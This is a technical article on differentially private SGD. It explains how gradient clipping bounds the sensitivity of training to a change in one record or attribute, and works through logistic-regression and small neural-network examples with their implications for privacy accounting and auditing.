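# Gradient clipping and the sensitivity of DP-SGD to a change in one attribute

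## Differential privacy, gradient clipping and the measurement of leakage

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) is the most common method for training a neural network on sensitive data with a proven limit on what the result can reveal about any one person. This guarantee is called differential privacy, and Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, list the US Census, Microsoft's telemetry and a Google project on large language models among its uses. At every training step, DP-SGD clips each example's gradient, shortening it if it exceeds a fixed maximum length, and then adds random noise in proportion to that maximum.

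Suppose a hospital trains a model in this way on its patients' records. Someone who has the model and knows all but one field of a patient's record tries to infer the missing field, which might be a diagnosis, an age or a number of cigarettes per day. Clipping gives an easily computed upper limit on how much the model helps, but for many fields this limit is far above the true value. The size of the gap depends on the model and the field, and for neural networks nobody has a useful general formula for it.

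A *record* is one training example with all its fields, including the label the model is trained to predict. An *attribute* is one of those fields.

### The definition

Differential privacy compares two runs of the same randomised procedure, on two datasets D and D′ that are almost the same. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced the idea in 2006. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of *neighbouring* datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

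Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

"Neighbouring" datasets usually differ in one record, but "differ" can be defined in more than one way, and the choice matters a good deal. The δ is a small allowance for failure. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, whose paper *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) gave DP-SGD its present form, prefer δ to be smaller than one divided by the number of records.

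Suppose an attacker has narrowed the missing field down to two values and thinks them equally likely. If the two versions of the dataset count as neighbours, and δ is small enough to ignore, no output can shift those odds by more than a factor of e^ε. At ε = 1, the attacker's confidence in the right value can rise from 50% to at most 73%. At ε = 8, the factor is about 3,000, so the bound guarantees almost no protection. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites results from 2022 in which private training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, needed an ε of about 8 to pass 80% accuracy. Privacy at that setting depends on the real leakage being smaller than the bound.

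Differential privacy limits only what an attacker can learn from the patient's own record. If the other patients' records show that heavy smokers tend to have damaged lungs, the attacker can still apply this to the patient, and could do so equally well if the hospital had recorded a different value for him.

The usual way to make a computation private is to add noise to its result, and the amount depends on the computation's *sensitivity*: the largest distance by which the result can move between two neighbouring datasets,

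max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length, also called the L2 norm. The Gaussian mechanism releases f(D) plus independent normal noise in every coordinate, with a standard deviation proportional to the sensitivity. Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, give an exact picture of the protection. If the noise is k times the sensitivity, then telling D from D′ by the output is no easier than telling one draw from a bell curve centred at 0 from one draw from a bell curve centred at 1/k, both of standard deviation 1. With k = 1 the curves overlap heavily, and with k = 10 they nearly coincide.

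### One step of DP-SGD

Abadi and colleagues control the influence of each record at every step of training. They do this because nobody has a tight description of how a network's final parameters depend on one record. If the hospital trained as usual and added noise only to the finished model, it would need enough noise to cover the worst case, which would make the model useless.

A model's parameters are a long list of numbers. The loss measures the model's error on a record. The *gradient* of the loss for that record is a vector with one coordinate per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the error grows fastest. One step of DP-SGD works as follows.

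1. The trainer draws a random batch. Each record enters it with probability q, the *sampling rate*, independently of the others.
2. For every record in the batch, the trainer computes the gradient g at the current parameters.
3. The trainer replaces each g by clip(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖). A gradient shorter than the *clipping norm* C stays as it is, and a longer one shrinks to length C without changing direction.
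4. The trainer adds up the clipped gradients.
5. To every coordinate of the sum the trainer adds normal noise with standard deviation σC, where σ is the *noise multiplier*.
6. The trainer divides by the expected batch size and moves the parameters a small distance against the resulting arrow.

Ordinary training also uses clipping, for stability, but Abadi and colleagues note that clipping the average over the batch is usually enough there. Privacy requires clipping each example's gradient before averaging, because one very large gradient could otherwise determine the direction of the average.

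Before clipping became standard, privacy proofs assumed a known maximum length for every gradient. Chen, Wu and Hong (2020), in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD*, point out that for deep networks this maximum is not known in advance and may not be computable, because it involves the worst case over all examples and all pairs of parameter settings. Clipping solves this problem by imposing a maximum length on each gradient.

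Clipping can push a model away from its optimum, which they illustrate with a model of a single parameter x. Three records hold the numbers −3, −3 and 9, and the loss on a record a is ½(x − a)². The best x is the mean, 1, where the gradients are 4, 4 and −8 and cancel. Clipping with C = 1 changes them to 1, 1 and −1, which average 1/3, so training moves x away from 1.

The formal guarantee depends on the noise multiplier σ, not on the clipping threshold C. With σ fixed, doubling C doubles both the maximum length of a clipped gradient and the standard deviation of the noise, so their ratio stays the same.

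### From single steps to one ε

A training run has thousands of steps, and each one leaks a little information. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) treats the whole run as a repeated composition of Gaussian mechanisms on random subsamples of the data, as most accounting does. The accounting software starts from the worst case for a single step. It then allows for sampling, since at q = 0.01 a given record is absent from 99 batches in 100 and the attacker does not know which ones. Finally, it combines the steps. Because the noise is fresh each time, the total grows much more slowly than the number of steps. In the bound that Abadi and colleagues proved, ε grows roughly as q√T/σ for T steps, so a run four times as long has about twice the ε. Their worked example has q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps. An older composition theorem gives an ε of 9.34 for this run, and their own method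 gives 1.26 for the same algorithm and noise because its proof is tighter. More recent accountants combine the steps numerically with a fast Fourier transform, as *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (2024) explains.

The resulting upper bound is the *accounted ε*. It is calculated from σ, q, the number of steps, δ and the definition of a neighbour. The calculation uses no information about the patients, the model's architecture or the field that the attacker wants to know. Shuffling has weaker provable guarantees than independent sampling, but according to Ertan and van Dijk, most implementations shuffle the data and split it into fixed-size batches, then report an ε computed as if each record had been sampled independently for each batch.

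If a patient's record changes, the parameters after the first affected step change too, and with them the gradients of all the other patients at every later step. With Gaussian noise, the analysis does not have to track these later changes. Pillutla and colleagues set out a theorem, which they credit to Denisov and co-workers, showing that a bound on how far the gradient can move at arbitrary fixed parameters gives the same guarantee for real training, where the parameters depend on earlier noisy results. Roughly, this is because an attacker who watches every update already knows the current parameters and only has to judge which dataset fits the next update better. The analysis can therefore take two versions of one patient's record, hold the parameters fixed, and compare the two gradients.

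### Which datasets are neighbours

Picture the clipped gradient of a record as an arrow of length at most C.

Under *add/remove adjacency*, D′ has one record more or less than D. The two sums of clipped gradients then differ by one clipped gradient, whose norm is at most C, so the sensitivity is C. Abadi and colleagues used this definition, and in their experiments the record added or removed is an image-label pair. Add/remove adjacency suits sampling that includes each record independently at random, and Pillutla and colleagues call it natural for a person who is considering withdrawing their data. The related zero-out adjacency replaces the removed record with an empty one whose gradient is zero, which keeps the size of the dataset fixed and again gives a sensitivity of C.

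Under *substitute adjacency*, one record is replaced by another, so the sums differ by the distance between the two records' clipped gradients. If both gradients have length C, that distance is zero when they point the same way, √2·C when they are at a right angle, and 2C, the maximum, when they point in opposite directions. Pillutla and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with C = 1, in which removing a gradient can move the sum from 1 to 0, while replacing it can move the sum from 1 to −1. The noise is still σC, so relative to the sensitivity it is half as large as under add/remove adjacency.

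The hospital case calls for *attribute adjacency*, in which D and D′ differ only in one attribute of one record. Any such pair is also adjacent under substitute adjacency, with the patient's altered record as the replacement, so the bound of 2C still holds. Clipping alone does not give a smaller bound, because it limits only the length of each gradient, and the gradients for the original and altered records may point in opposite directions.

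Changing one attribute can reverse the direction of a clipped gradient. In the one-parameter model of Chen and colleagues, suppose that x = 0, C = 1 and a record holds the number 3. Its gradient is −3, which clips to −1. Changing the number to −3 makes the gradient 3, which clips to 1, so the clipped gradient moves by 2C, the maximum possible. Changing the number from 3 to 4 instead makes the gradient −4, which also clips to −1, so the change has no effect at this step. The effect of changing an attribute therefore depends on the values before and after. Ertan and van Dijk stress more generally that sensitivity describes the worst case over neighbouring datasets and places no requirement on any individual record's gradient.

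### Clipping as projection

Clipping never increases the distance between two gradients. The function clip(g) returns the point nearest to g inside a ball of radius C around the origin, which is why Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, describe it as a projection. A ball is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), and projection onto a convex set never moves two points further apart.

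The proof takes a few lines. Let p and p′ be the clipped versions of g and g′. Since p is the nearest point of the ball to g, the arrow from p to g cannot lean towards any other point of the ball, p′ included; otherwise a small step in that direction would bring one nearer to g. The same holds with the roles exchanged. Written as inner products:

(g − p)·(p′ − p) ≤ 0 and (g′ − p′)·(p − p′) ≤ 0.

Adding the two and rearranging gives

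‖p − p′‖² ≤ (g − g′)·(p − p′) ≤ ‖g − g′‖ · ‖p − p′‖,

and division by ‖p − p′‖ leaves ‖p − p′‖ ≤ ‖g − g′‖. *Differentially Private SGD Without Clipping Bias* (2023) relies on a companion fact, that the parts which clipping cuts off, g − p and g′ − p′, lie no further apart than the original gradients either.

Clipping never increases the distance between two gradients, but this property depends on leaving gradients shorter than C unchanged. A rule that also stretched short gradients to length C would turn 0.01 and −0.01 into C and −C, increasing their difference from 0.02 to 2C, the largest possible between two gradients of length at most C.

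Together with the maximum of 2C, projection gives a bound with two terms for any change in a record:

‖clip(g) − clip(g′)‖ ≤ min(2C, ‖g − g′‖).

With C = 1, the gradients (3, 4) and (3, −4) are 8 apart. They clip to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), which are 1.6 apart, compared with the bound of 2. When both gradients are at least C long, as here, the distance after clipping is exactly 2C·sin(φ/2), where φ is the angle between them. An attribute that turns a long gradient by 10 degrees therefore moves the clipped gradient by about 0.17C, however long the originals were.

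The bound 2C is *data-independent*. It holds for every dataset and every state of the model, and the trainer knows it before seeing any records. Someone with the record and the model can find the unclipped movement ‖g − g′‖ by computing the two gradients and subtracting, but the result holds only for that record, those two values and those parameters. It is a *data-dependent* bound, so a privacy accountant may not use it as though it applied to everyone. Making it data-independent requires proving a limit on ‖g − g′‖ over all records and all parameters, which is very similar to the problem that clipping was introduced to avoid.

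Leakage depends steeply on how far an attribute change moves the clipped gradient, so that distance is worth measuring. Ertan and van Dijk describe the strongest attacker in the theory, who knows the clipped gradients of all the other records in the batch and subtracts them, leaving only the target's contribution plus noise. In the hospital case, the attacker must then decide which of two vectors, a distance d apart, the noise is centred on. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) works out the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of how much more probable the observation is under one dataset than under the other. Its average is d²/(2s²) for noise of standard deviation s. With s = C, that is, σ = 1, an attribute change that moves the clipped gradient by 2C has an average loss of 2 in a step that includes the record. A change that moves it by 0.1C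 has an average loss of 0.005, which is 400 times smaller. A privacy accountant that uses only the clipping bound has to assume a movement of 2C in both cases.

With σ fixed, the choice of clipping threshold C affects how easily the attribute can be detected, which the accounted ε does not reflect. If both versions of a patient's gradient are shorter than C, raising C leaves the distance between them unchanged but increases the noise σC, so the attribute becomes harder to detect and the model becomes noisier. If C is low enough, clipping gives every non-zero gradient the same length, and detectability then depends only on the angle between the two versions.

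### Membership and attributes

In *membership inference*, an attacker tries to determine whether a person's record was in the training data. If the data come from a clinic for a single disease, membership alone may reveal the person's diagnosis. The attacker in the hospital example already knows that the patient was treated there and wants to learn the value of one field. This is *attribute inference*, also commonly called label inference when the field is the label.

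*Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Jälkö and colleagues, 2026) matches these attacks with the notions of adjacency. A guarantee under add/remove adjacency limits membership inference at the stated ε. Limiting inference about the attributes of someone known to be in the data requires a guarantee under substitute adjacency. An add/remove guarantee implies one, but with substantially weaker parameters. The paper notes that most software libraries for private training, including the widely used Opacus, compute ε under add/remove adjacency. A hospital that reads this ε as a limit on inference of a patient's diagnosis would overestimate its patients' protection.

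An ε from add/remove accounting can be too low for a change in one attribute, because it allows for adding or removing one clipped gradient, whereas changing an attribute replaces one clipped gradient with another. An ε from substitute accounting is valid but may be much too high, because it allows for the two gradients to point in opposite directions, even though changing the attribute may barely alter the gradient's direction.

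### Auditing

Accounting proves an upper bound on leakage, while an audit finds a lower bound by attacking the training procedure and counting successes. Nasr and colleagues set up the audit as a game. A *crafter* chooses two neighbouring datasets, D and D′. A *trainer* picks one at random and trains on it. A *distinguisher*, who knows both datasets, guesses from the output which one the trainer used. To test leakage of an attribute, the two datasets would contain the same patient with different values in one field. More often, the crafter plants a *canary*, an artificial record or even an artificial gradient designed to make the distinguisher's task as easy as possible.

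A single game proves nothing, since a coin toss wins half the time. The auditor plays it over and over and records two error rates: the false positive rate FPR, the share of runs on D in which the distinguisher says D′, and the false negative rate FNR, the share of runs on D′ in which the distinguisher says D. The definition of differential privacy ties them together. Take S to be the set of outputs that lead to the guess D′. An output falls into S with probability 1 − FNR when the trainer used D′, and with probability FPR when the trainer used D. Hence 1 − FNR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, or

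ε ≥ ln((1 − FNR − δ)/FPR).

With 5% false positives, 30% false negatives and a negligible δ, the lower bound on ε is ln(0.70/0.05) = ln 14, about 2.6. Swapping the two error rates gives a second valid lower bound, ln(0.95/0.30), about 1.2, and the auditor keeps the larger value. If the accountant had certified an ε of 2 for the same notion of adjacency, and the error rates were exact, the proof or the code would contain a mistake.

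Measured error rates are estimates, so auditors use the upper ends of their confidence intervals instead. The resulting lower bound on ε is called the *audited ε*. If the 5% and 30% error rates came from 1,000 runs on each dataset, the bound at the usual 95% confidence level drops from 2.6 to about 2.3; with 100 runs on each, it drops to about 1.7. Nasr and colleagues repeated most of their attacks 1,000 times and calculate that even a distinguisher that made no errors could not have demonstrated an ε above 5.60. Their simplest set of attacks alone took 3,000 hours of GPU time.

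The attacker's access matters as much as the number of runs. Standard accounting assumes an attacker who observes every intermediate update and can choose gradients. Nasr and colleagues explain that nobody wants to assume such a strong attacker, but that there was no known way to prove a better bound for deep networks by assuming a weaker one. Most real attackers see only the finished model, or only its answers to queries. Modi and colleagues therefore distinguish the true ε of a procedure from the upper bound given by a proof and the lower bound that a particular set of attacks can certify. With strong canaries, audits have brought the two bounds close together.

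A low audited ε is harder to interpret than a high one. Nasr and colleagues say a low value may mean that the proof is too pessimistic or that the attack is too weak. When the datasets differ in a single attribute, it could also mean that the change barely changes the gradient, so even a perfect attack would find little leakage.

The hospital therefore needs separate names and separate evidence for three quantities. Suppose C = 1 and the unknown field is the number of cigarettes smoked per day. The first quantity is the limit guaranteed by clipping, under which a change in this field moves the summed gradient by at most 2 for any patient at any stage of training. The second is the actual movement. Changing ten cigarettes to none for this patient at this step may move the sum by 0.1, but someone must compute both gradients to find out. The third is what an attack on the finished model can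 detect, which may be nothing, since noise from thousands of steps and the attacker's own limitations make the change hard to infer. The accounted ε comes from the guarantee and the audited ε from the attack, and the actual movement can't be determined from either.

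## Logistic regression: one attribute's effect derived by hand

Logistic regression is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how one attribute affects the clipped gradient. Suppose the hospital wants to predict whether a patient has lung disease. The model multiplies each attribute by its own weight, adds the products to get a score s = w·x, and converts the score into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of −1 gives about 27%. The label y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise.

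The loss is −ln p if y = 1 and −ln(1 − p) if y = 0. Its derivative with respect to the score is p − y in both cases. The score in turn changes with each weight at a rate equal to the matching attribute, so the gradient is

g = (p − y)x.

This gradient is the patient's list of attributes multiplied by the prediction error. Song, Steinke and colleagues (2020), in *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent*, study the wider family of generalized linear models, in which the loss depends on the weights only through w·x, so every gradient is a multiple of x.

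Clipping the gradient (p − y)x to length C can only shrink the multiplier p − y, by capping the size of this error at C/‖x‖. For convex models of this kind, Song and colleagues show that training with clipped gradients is equivalent to ordinary training on a modified loss whose slope stops growing once it reaches the cap.

### Changing one attribute

Let attribute j record whether the patient smokes, with 0 for no and 1 for yes, and suppose the record holds a 0. Changing it to 1 turns x into x′ = x + e_j, where e_j is the vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The prediction changes too, from p to p′. The new gradient is (p′ − y)(x + e_j), and subtracting the old one leaves

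g′ − g = (p′ − p)x + (p′ − y)e_j.

The term (p′ − y)e_j is the direct effect. The coordinate for smoking was zero and now holds the prediction error. The term (p′ − p)x is the indirect effect. Smoking changes the prediction, and the prediction error multiplies every attribute, so every coordinate with a non-zero attribute also changes. *Integrating Feature Correlation in Differential Privacy with Applications in DP-ERM* (2026) makes this point about labels and adds noise to all coordinates for that reason. The formula shows that changing an ordinary attribute also affects all these coordinates whenever its weight is not zero.

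Now suppose a patient doesn't have the disease (y = 0), and nine attributes other than smoking are 1 and the rest are 0, so ‖x‖ = √9 = 3. Let the score be −1, the weight of smoking 0.5, and C = 1. Changing smoking from 0 to 1 raises the score to −0.5 and the predicted probability from 0.269 to 0.378. The gradient changes by 0.109 in each of the nine coordinates and by 0.378 in the smoking coordinate, a total distance of 0.50 before clipping.

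The original gradient has length 0.269 × 3 = 0.81, so clipping doesn't change it. The new one has length 0.378 × √10 = 1.19, so clipping shortens it to 1, and each of its ten coordinates becomes 1/√10 = 0.316. The nine shared coordinates then differ by 0.047 and the smoking coordinate by 0.316. The distance between the two clipped gradients is √(9 × 0.047² + 0.316²), or about 0.35, which is 17% of the maximum of 2C that clipping guarantees.

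### Changing the label

If the hospital had instead recorded the same non-smoking patient as having the disease, the attributes and the prediction would be the same, but the error would change from 0.269 to 0.269 − 1 = −0.731. The gradient would point in the opposite direction, with length 2.19 before clipping and 1 after. The distance between the two clipped gradients would therefore be the sum of their lengths, 0.81 + 1 = 1.81, or 90% of 2C.

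| Version of the record | Prediction error p − y | Gradient length | Length after clipping | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.269 | 0.81 | 0.81 | – |
| Smoking changed | 0.378 | 1.19 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Label changed | −0.731 | 2.19 | 1 | 1.81 |

Changing a patient's label reverses the direction of the gradient, whatever the weights are. The probability p is always strictly between 0 and 1, so p − y is positive for patients without the disease and negative for patients with it. Before clipping, the distance between the two gradients is exactly ‖x‖, because the label enters the gradient only through the term −yx. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (Mahloujifar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) separates this term from the rest of the gradient to build a training method that protects only labels.

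At the start of training, all weights are zero and every prediction is 50%. Our patient's gradient has length 1.5 under either label, and clipping shortens it to length 1. Changing the label moves the clipped gradient by the full 2C, while changing the smoking attribute moves it by 0.32.

Several attacks exploit this reversal. *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) considers an advertising platform and an advertiser who train one network together. Only the advertiser knows who bought the product, and it sends the platform a gradient for each user that contains the same factor p − y. On the Criteo advertising data, comparing each gradient's direction with that of one known buyer's gradient separated buyers from non-buyers perfectly at every training stage the paper plots. Ranking users by gradient length alone worked slightly less well, with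 a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experiment doesn't measure leakage from DP-SGD, because the advertiser added no noise. But if the advertiser had clipped all the gradients to one length, the platform could still have used their directions.

With more than two classes, the model has one output per class, and only the true class has a negative error. *iDLG* (2020) uses this rule to read an example's label from its gradient. Some evidence suggests that different labels also produce opposing gradients deeper inside networks. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) trained an image classifier on data with some false labels and compared the average gradients of the mislabelled and correctly labelled images. While the network was learning the false labels, the cosine similarity between the two averages (1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions)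 was below −0.75 in all layers most of the time. This is weaker evidence than changing the label of a single image would give, because the two groups contain different images.

### From distance to guessing

To see how much a distance of 0.35 helps an attacker, suppose that every record enters the batch for one step, that σ = 1, and that the attacker knows everything except whether the patient smokes. As before, the attacker must distinguish two known vectors, a distance Δ apart, through the noise.

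If the attacker considers both values equally likely, the best strategy is to choose the vector nearer to the observation. Only the noise along the line joining the two vectors matters, and the guess is wrong when that noise exceeds Δ/2 in the wrong direction. The success rate is therefore

Φ(Δ / 2σC),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For the change in smoking this is Φ(0.17), or about 57%. For the change of label it is Φ(0.90), about 82%, and for the clipping bound of 2C it is Φ(1), about 84%.

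The bound of 2C is almost exact for a change in this patient's label but much too large for a change in smoking. A trainer who used 2C to limit the attacker to 57% would need σ = 5.8, nearly six times the noise required by the gradient's actual movement when smoking changes.

Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference*, reach the same success rate through the *total variation* between the two noisy distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. For the smoking attribute it is 0.14, so the success rate is 1/2 + 0.14/2 = 57%. The total variation also limits attackers who start with better information. Cherubin and colleagues measure an attacker's advantage as the gain in success rate divided by the largest possible gain, and they rely on an earlier theorem that this advantage is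 greatest for two equally likely values. An attacker who is already 90% sure that the patient doesn't smoke could gain at most 10 percentage points, so the step can raise the success rate by at most 0.14 × 10 = 1.4 points, to 91.4%. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) uses total variation in a similar way for several kinds of attack, and notes that standard accounting software can already compute a limit on it, as the δ at ε = 0.

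The 57% success rate is for one step, and the rate can be much higher over a whole training run. If an attacker sees every full-batch update, the movements from separate steps combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so 100 steps with a movement of 0.35 each are equivalent to one step with a movement of 3.5. At σ = 1, the success rate would then be about 96%.

### A bound for every patient and every set of weights

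The distance of 0.35 depends on the data, so a privacy accountant can't use it. But for logistic regression, the gradient formula also gives a bound that doesn't depend on the data and is smaller than 2C.

Keep the label fixed and change only smoking. The errors p − y and p′ − y then have the same sign, both positive for a patient without the disease and both negative for a patient with it. Hence the gradients (p − y)x and (p′ − y)x′ form the same angle φ as x and x′ themselves, and neither the weights nor clipping can change it. If k other attributes are 1 and the rest are 0, then

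cos φ = x·x′ / (‖x‖ ‖x′‖) = k / √(k(k + 1)) = √(k/(k + 1)).

The angle is 45 degrees when k = 1 and about 18 degrees when k = 9, as for our patient, and it keeps shrinking as k grows. Most models include an intercept, a constant input of 1, so k is at least 1 for everyone.

Let a be the length of the longer clipped gradient and b the length of the shorter one. The square of the distance between them is

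a² + b² − 2ab cos φ = a² − b(2a cos φ − b).

When φ is at most 45 degrees, 2 cos φ is at least 1.41, so 2a cos φ is greater than b and the expression in brackets is positive. The distance is therefore at most a, which is at most C. Without an intercept, a patient could have k = 0 and therefore a zero gradient before the change. The distance moved is then the length of the new clipped gradient, which is also at most C.

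So the attribute sensitivity of smoking in this model is at most C for any patient and any weights, half the 2C bound that clipping alone guarantees. After one full-batch step at σ = 1, the attacker can guess correctly at most 69% of the time, compared with 84% under the 2C bound. For full-batch training, an ε computed under add/remove adjacency, which assumes a sensitivity of C, is therefore valid for a change in smoking but too low for a change in the label. With randomly sampled batches, adding or removing a record and changing smoking status require different privacy calculations, so the same ε may not be valid for both even if their sensitivities are equal.

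Published bounds often don't account for the angle between the two gradients. *Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) bounds the difference between two records' gradients by adding their maximum lengths. This is reasonable when the whole record can change, since a new label can reverse the gradient. *Stabilization of Perturbed Loss Function* (2025) considers changes in a single feature but still uses a bound of 2C once the gradient is long enough to be clipped. That bound is safe, but for a yes-or-no attribute in logistic regression it is twice as large as necessary.

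### Large weights and capped weights

No constant smaller than C bounds the change in the clipped gradient for all weights. Suppose our patient's score without smoking is −4 and smoking has a weight of 5. Without smoking, the model gives about a 2% probability of disease. The patient is healthy, so the gradient has a length of only 0.05. With smoking, the score is 1 and the probability rises to 73%. The gradient's length grows to 2.31 and is clipped to 1, so the clipped gradient changes by 0.95. If the score is −10 and the weight is 20, the change is 0.9999, because the gradient is almost zero without smoking and is clipped to length C with it.

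A cap on the weight of smoking rules out this extreme case. If the weight lies between −B and B, changing the attribute multiplies the size of the prediction error by at most e^B and by at least e^(−B). Allowing for the extra coordinate in x′, the longer gradient is at most R = e^B·√((k + 1)/k) times as long as the shorter one. The shorter one can no longer vanish while the longer one reaches C, and the clipped movement is at most C times the larger of

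√(1 + 1/R² − 2 cos φ / R) and 2 sin(φ/2).

For patients with nine other attributes equal to 1, the bound is 0.88C with a cap of 2, 0.68C with a cap of 1, and 0.49C with a cap of 0.5. Our patient's 0.35 falls within the last of these. For a patient with only one other attribute equal to 1, the angle is wider, and the bound with a cap of 0.5 is no better than 0.77C.

An attribute can leak even when the model currently gives it a weight of zero. With nine attributes, changing that one can still move the clipped gradient by 0.32C. If smoking has zero weight, it doesn't affect the prediction, but the gradient still has a coordinate for it, which is zero for a non-smoker and p − y for a smoker. Training needs this coordinate to determine whether smoking should have a nonzero weight.

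The trainer can enforce a cap by moving the weight back to the nearest permitted value after each noisy step. This uses only what the noisy step has already released, so it causes no further privacy loss. Ziller, Usynin and colleagues (2021) extend the idea in *Sensitivity analysis in differentially private machine learning using hybrid automatic differentiation*. If the trainer restricts both the inputs and the weights to known ranges, the gradient has a maximum length and clipping may become unnecessary. They warn that restricting the weights can bias the model or hinder its training. If smoking is a strong predictor of lung disease, for example, a cap of 0.5 on its weight would make the model less accurate.

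### How the encoding can reverse the gradient

The bound of C depends on how the model represents smoking. So far, smoking has been a single input, coded 0 or 1. But Song and colleagues note that the vector x in a generalized linear model can also be a transformed version of the original attributes, and statisticians often add products of attributes as inputs. Such a product lets the effect of one attribute depend on another, for example if dust exposure is more harmful to smokers.

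Code smoking as −1 for no and +1 for yes, and consider a model whose only inputs are the products of smoking with each of the nine other attributes. Changing smoking from no to yes changes the sign of every input. The input vector x becomes −x, the score s becomes −s, and the predicted probability p becomes 1 − p. For a patient without the disease, the gradient changes from px to

(1 − p)(−x) = (p − 1)x.

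This is exactly the gradient the original record would have if its label were 1, so in this model a change in smoking has the same effect on the gradient as a change in diagnosis. With C = 1 and a score of −1 for the original record, the clipped gradient moves by 1.81, as it did when the label changed. If the score is 0, the two gradients point in opposite directions and both are clipped from length 1.5 to 1, so the movement is 2C. The movement is also 2C for any predicted probability between one third and two thirds.

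A model that uses only products is unusual, because smoking would have to reverse the effect of every other attribute. More commonly, the inputs include both the original attributes and the products. The original attributes don't change when smoking does, and for our patient the two input vectors are then at a right angle. The table compares four ways of encoding the same ten facts about this patient for logistic regression.

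| Inputs to the model | Angle between the two gradients | Movement if both gradients are at least C long | Upper limit for any weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine attributes, and smoking as 0 or 1 | 18° | 0.32C | C |
| Nine attributes, and smoking as −1 or +1 | 37° | 0.63C | C |
| Nine attributes, and their products with smoking | 90° | 1.41C | 1.41C |
| Only the products with smoking | 180° | 2C | 2C |

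Cherubin and colleagues use a similar abstract example to show that no general bound for attributes can improve on the bound for replacing a whole record. Their gradient function returns a vector of length C for one value of the attribute and the opposite vector for the other. They call this function contrived. Its two gradients are 2C apart at every step, whereas the product model's are 2C apart only while its predictions are uncertain. But the product model is an ordinary logistic regression, and when all its weights start at zero, its gradients are 2C apart at the first step.

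This cannot be seen from the lengths of the gradients. At a score of 0, the gradient has length 1.5 both before and after the change. Müller, Ziller and colleagues (2021), in *Partial sensitivity analysis in differential privacy*, propose measuring an attribute's contribution to privacy loss by how quickly the gradient's length changes with that attribute. Length is enough for membership, but how well an attacker can distinguish two values of an attribute also depends on the angle between their gradients. When Pradhan and colleagues look for a false label that is easy to detect, they therefore choose the one whose gradient has the lowest cosine similarity to the original.

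Clipping does not limit the angle between the two gradients, because the ball it projects onto extends equally far in all directions. In *Geometry of Sensitivity*, Xiao, Wan and Devadas (2023) argue that such a ball can be a loose and wasteful description of the changes that data can actually cause, and they replace it with shapes that allow more room in some directions than in others. The paper considers adding or removing whole records, but the ball is also loose for the yes-or-no attribute, because it allows an angle of 180 degrees when the attribute's two gradients can never be more than 45 degrees apart. The 45-degree limit came from the formula (p − y)x and the 0/1 coding. If the hospital trained all four models in the table with the same C, σ, sampling rate and number of steps, its software would report the same ε for each of them.

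## Neural networks: why the same derivation fails

In logistic regression, the gradient is the patient's list of attributes multiplied by a single number, the prediction error. Changing the smoking attribute never changes the sign of that number, so the gradient turns by at most 45 degrees. A neural network's gradient involves multiplying the attributes by many numbers, and changing one attribute can affect each number differently.

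The simplest network for the hospital has two layers of weights. In the first layer, unit i has a list of weights u_i, computes z_i = u_i·x, and passes on h_i = max(0, z_i). The function max(0, z), called ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The second layer multiplies each h_i by a weight v_i and adds the results to get the score s, which gives the probability p as before.

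Let a_i be 1 if unit i is on (z_i is positive) and 0 if it is off. The gradient has two parts:

- for each weight v_i: (p − y)h_i
- for each list of weights u_i: (p − y)v_i a_i x

### Where one attribute enters the gradient

Smoking affects the second expression in three ways. It is one of the attributes in x, it affects the loss derivative p − y through the prediction, and it helps determine which units are on. Logistic regression has no counterpart to this activation pattern.

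A change in the activation pattern alone can change the gradient a lot. An example is the same healthy patient, with nine attributes equal to 1, and a network with two units. Unit A has a weight of 0.1 on each of the nine attributes and −1.8 on smoking, unit B has the same weights with opposite signs, and both v weights are 1. If the patient doesn't smoke, A outputs 0.9 and B is off. If he does, B outputs 0.9 and A is off. The score is 0.9 and the predicted probability is 71% in both cases.

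The prediction doesn't depend on whether this patient smokes, but the gradient does. A non-smoker's gradient involves only the weights of A, and a smoker's only the weights of B, so the two gradients are perpendicular. Their lengths are 2.23 and 2.34. With C = 1, clipping shortens both to 1, which leaves them 1.41 apart, compared with 0.35 in the logistic regression example.

The two-layer network still has a bound below 2C when the label is fixed. Each entry of the first-layer gradient is an attribute times its unit's multiplier, (p − y)v_i a_i. The cosine of the angle between the old and new first-layer gradients is therefore the cosine between the old and new attributes times the cosine between the old and new multipliers. Neither cosine can be negative, because the attributes are coded 0 or 1, p − y keeps its sign, v_i is the same in both versions, and a_i is 0 or 1. The gradient with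 respect to v_i can't reverse sign either, since h_i is never negative. The angle between the full gradients is therefore at most 90 degrees, and the clipped gradient moves by at most √2·C for any weights.

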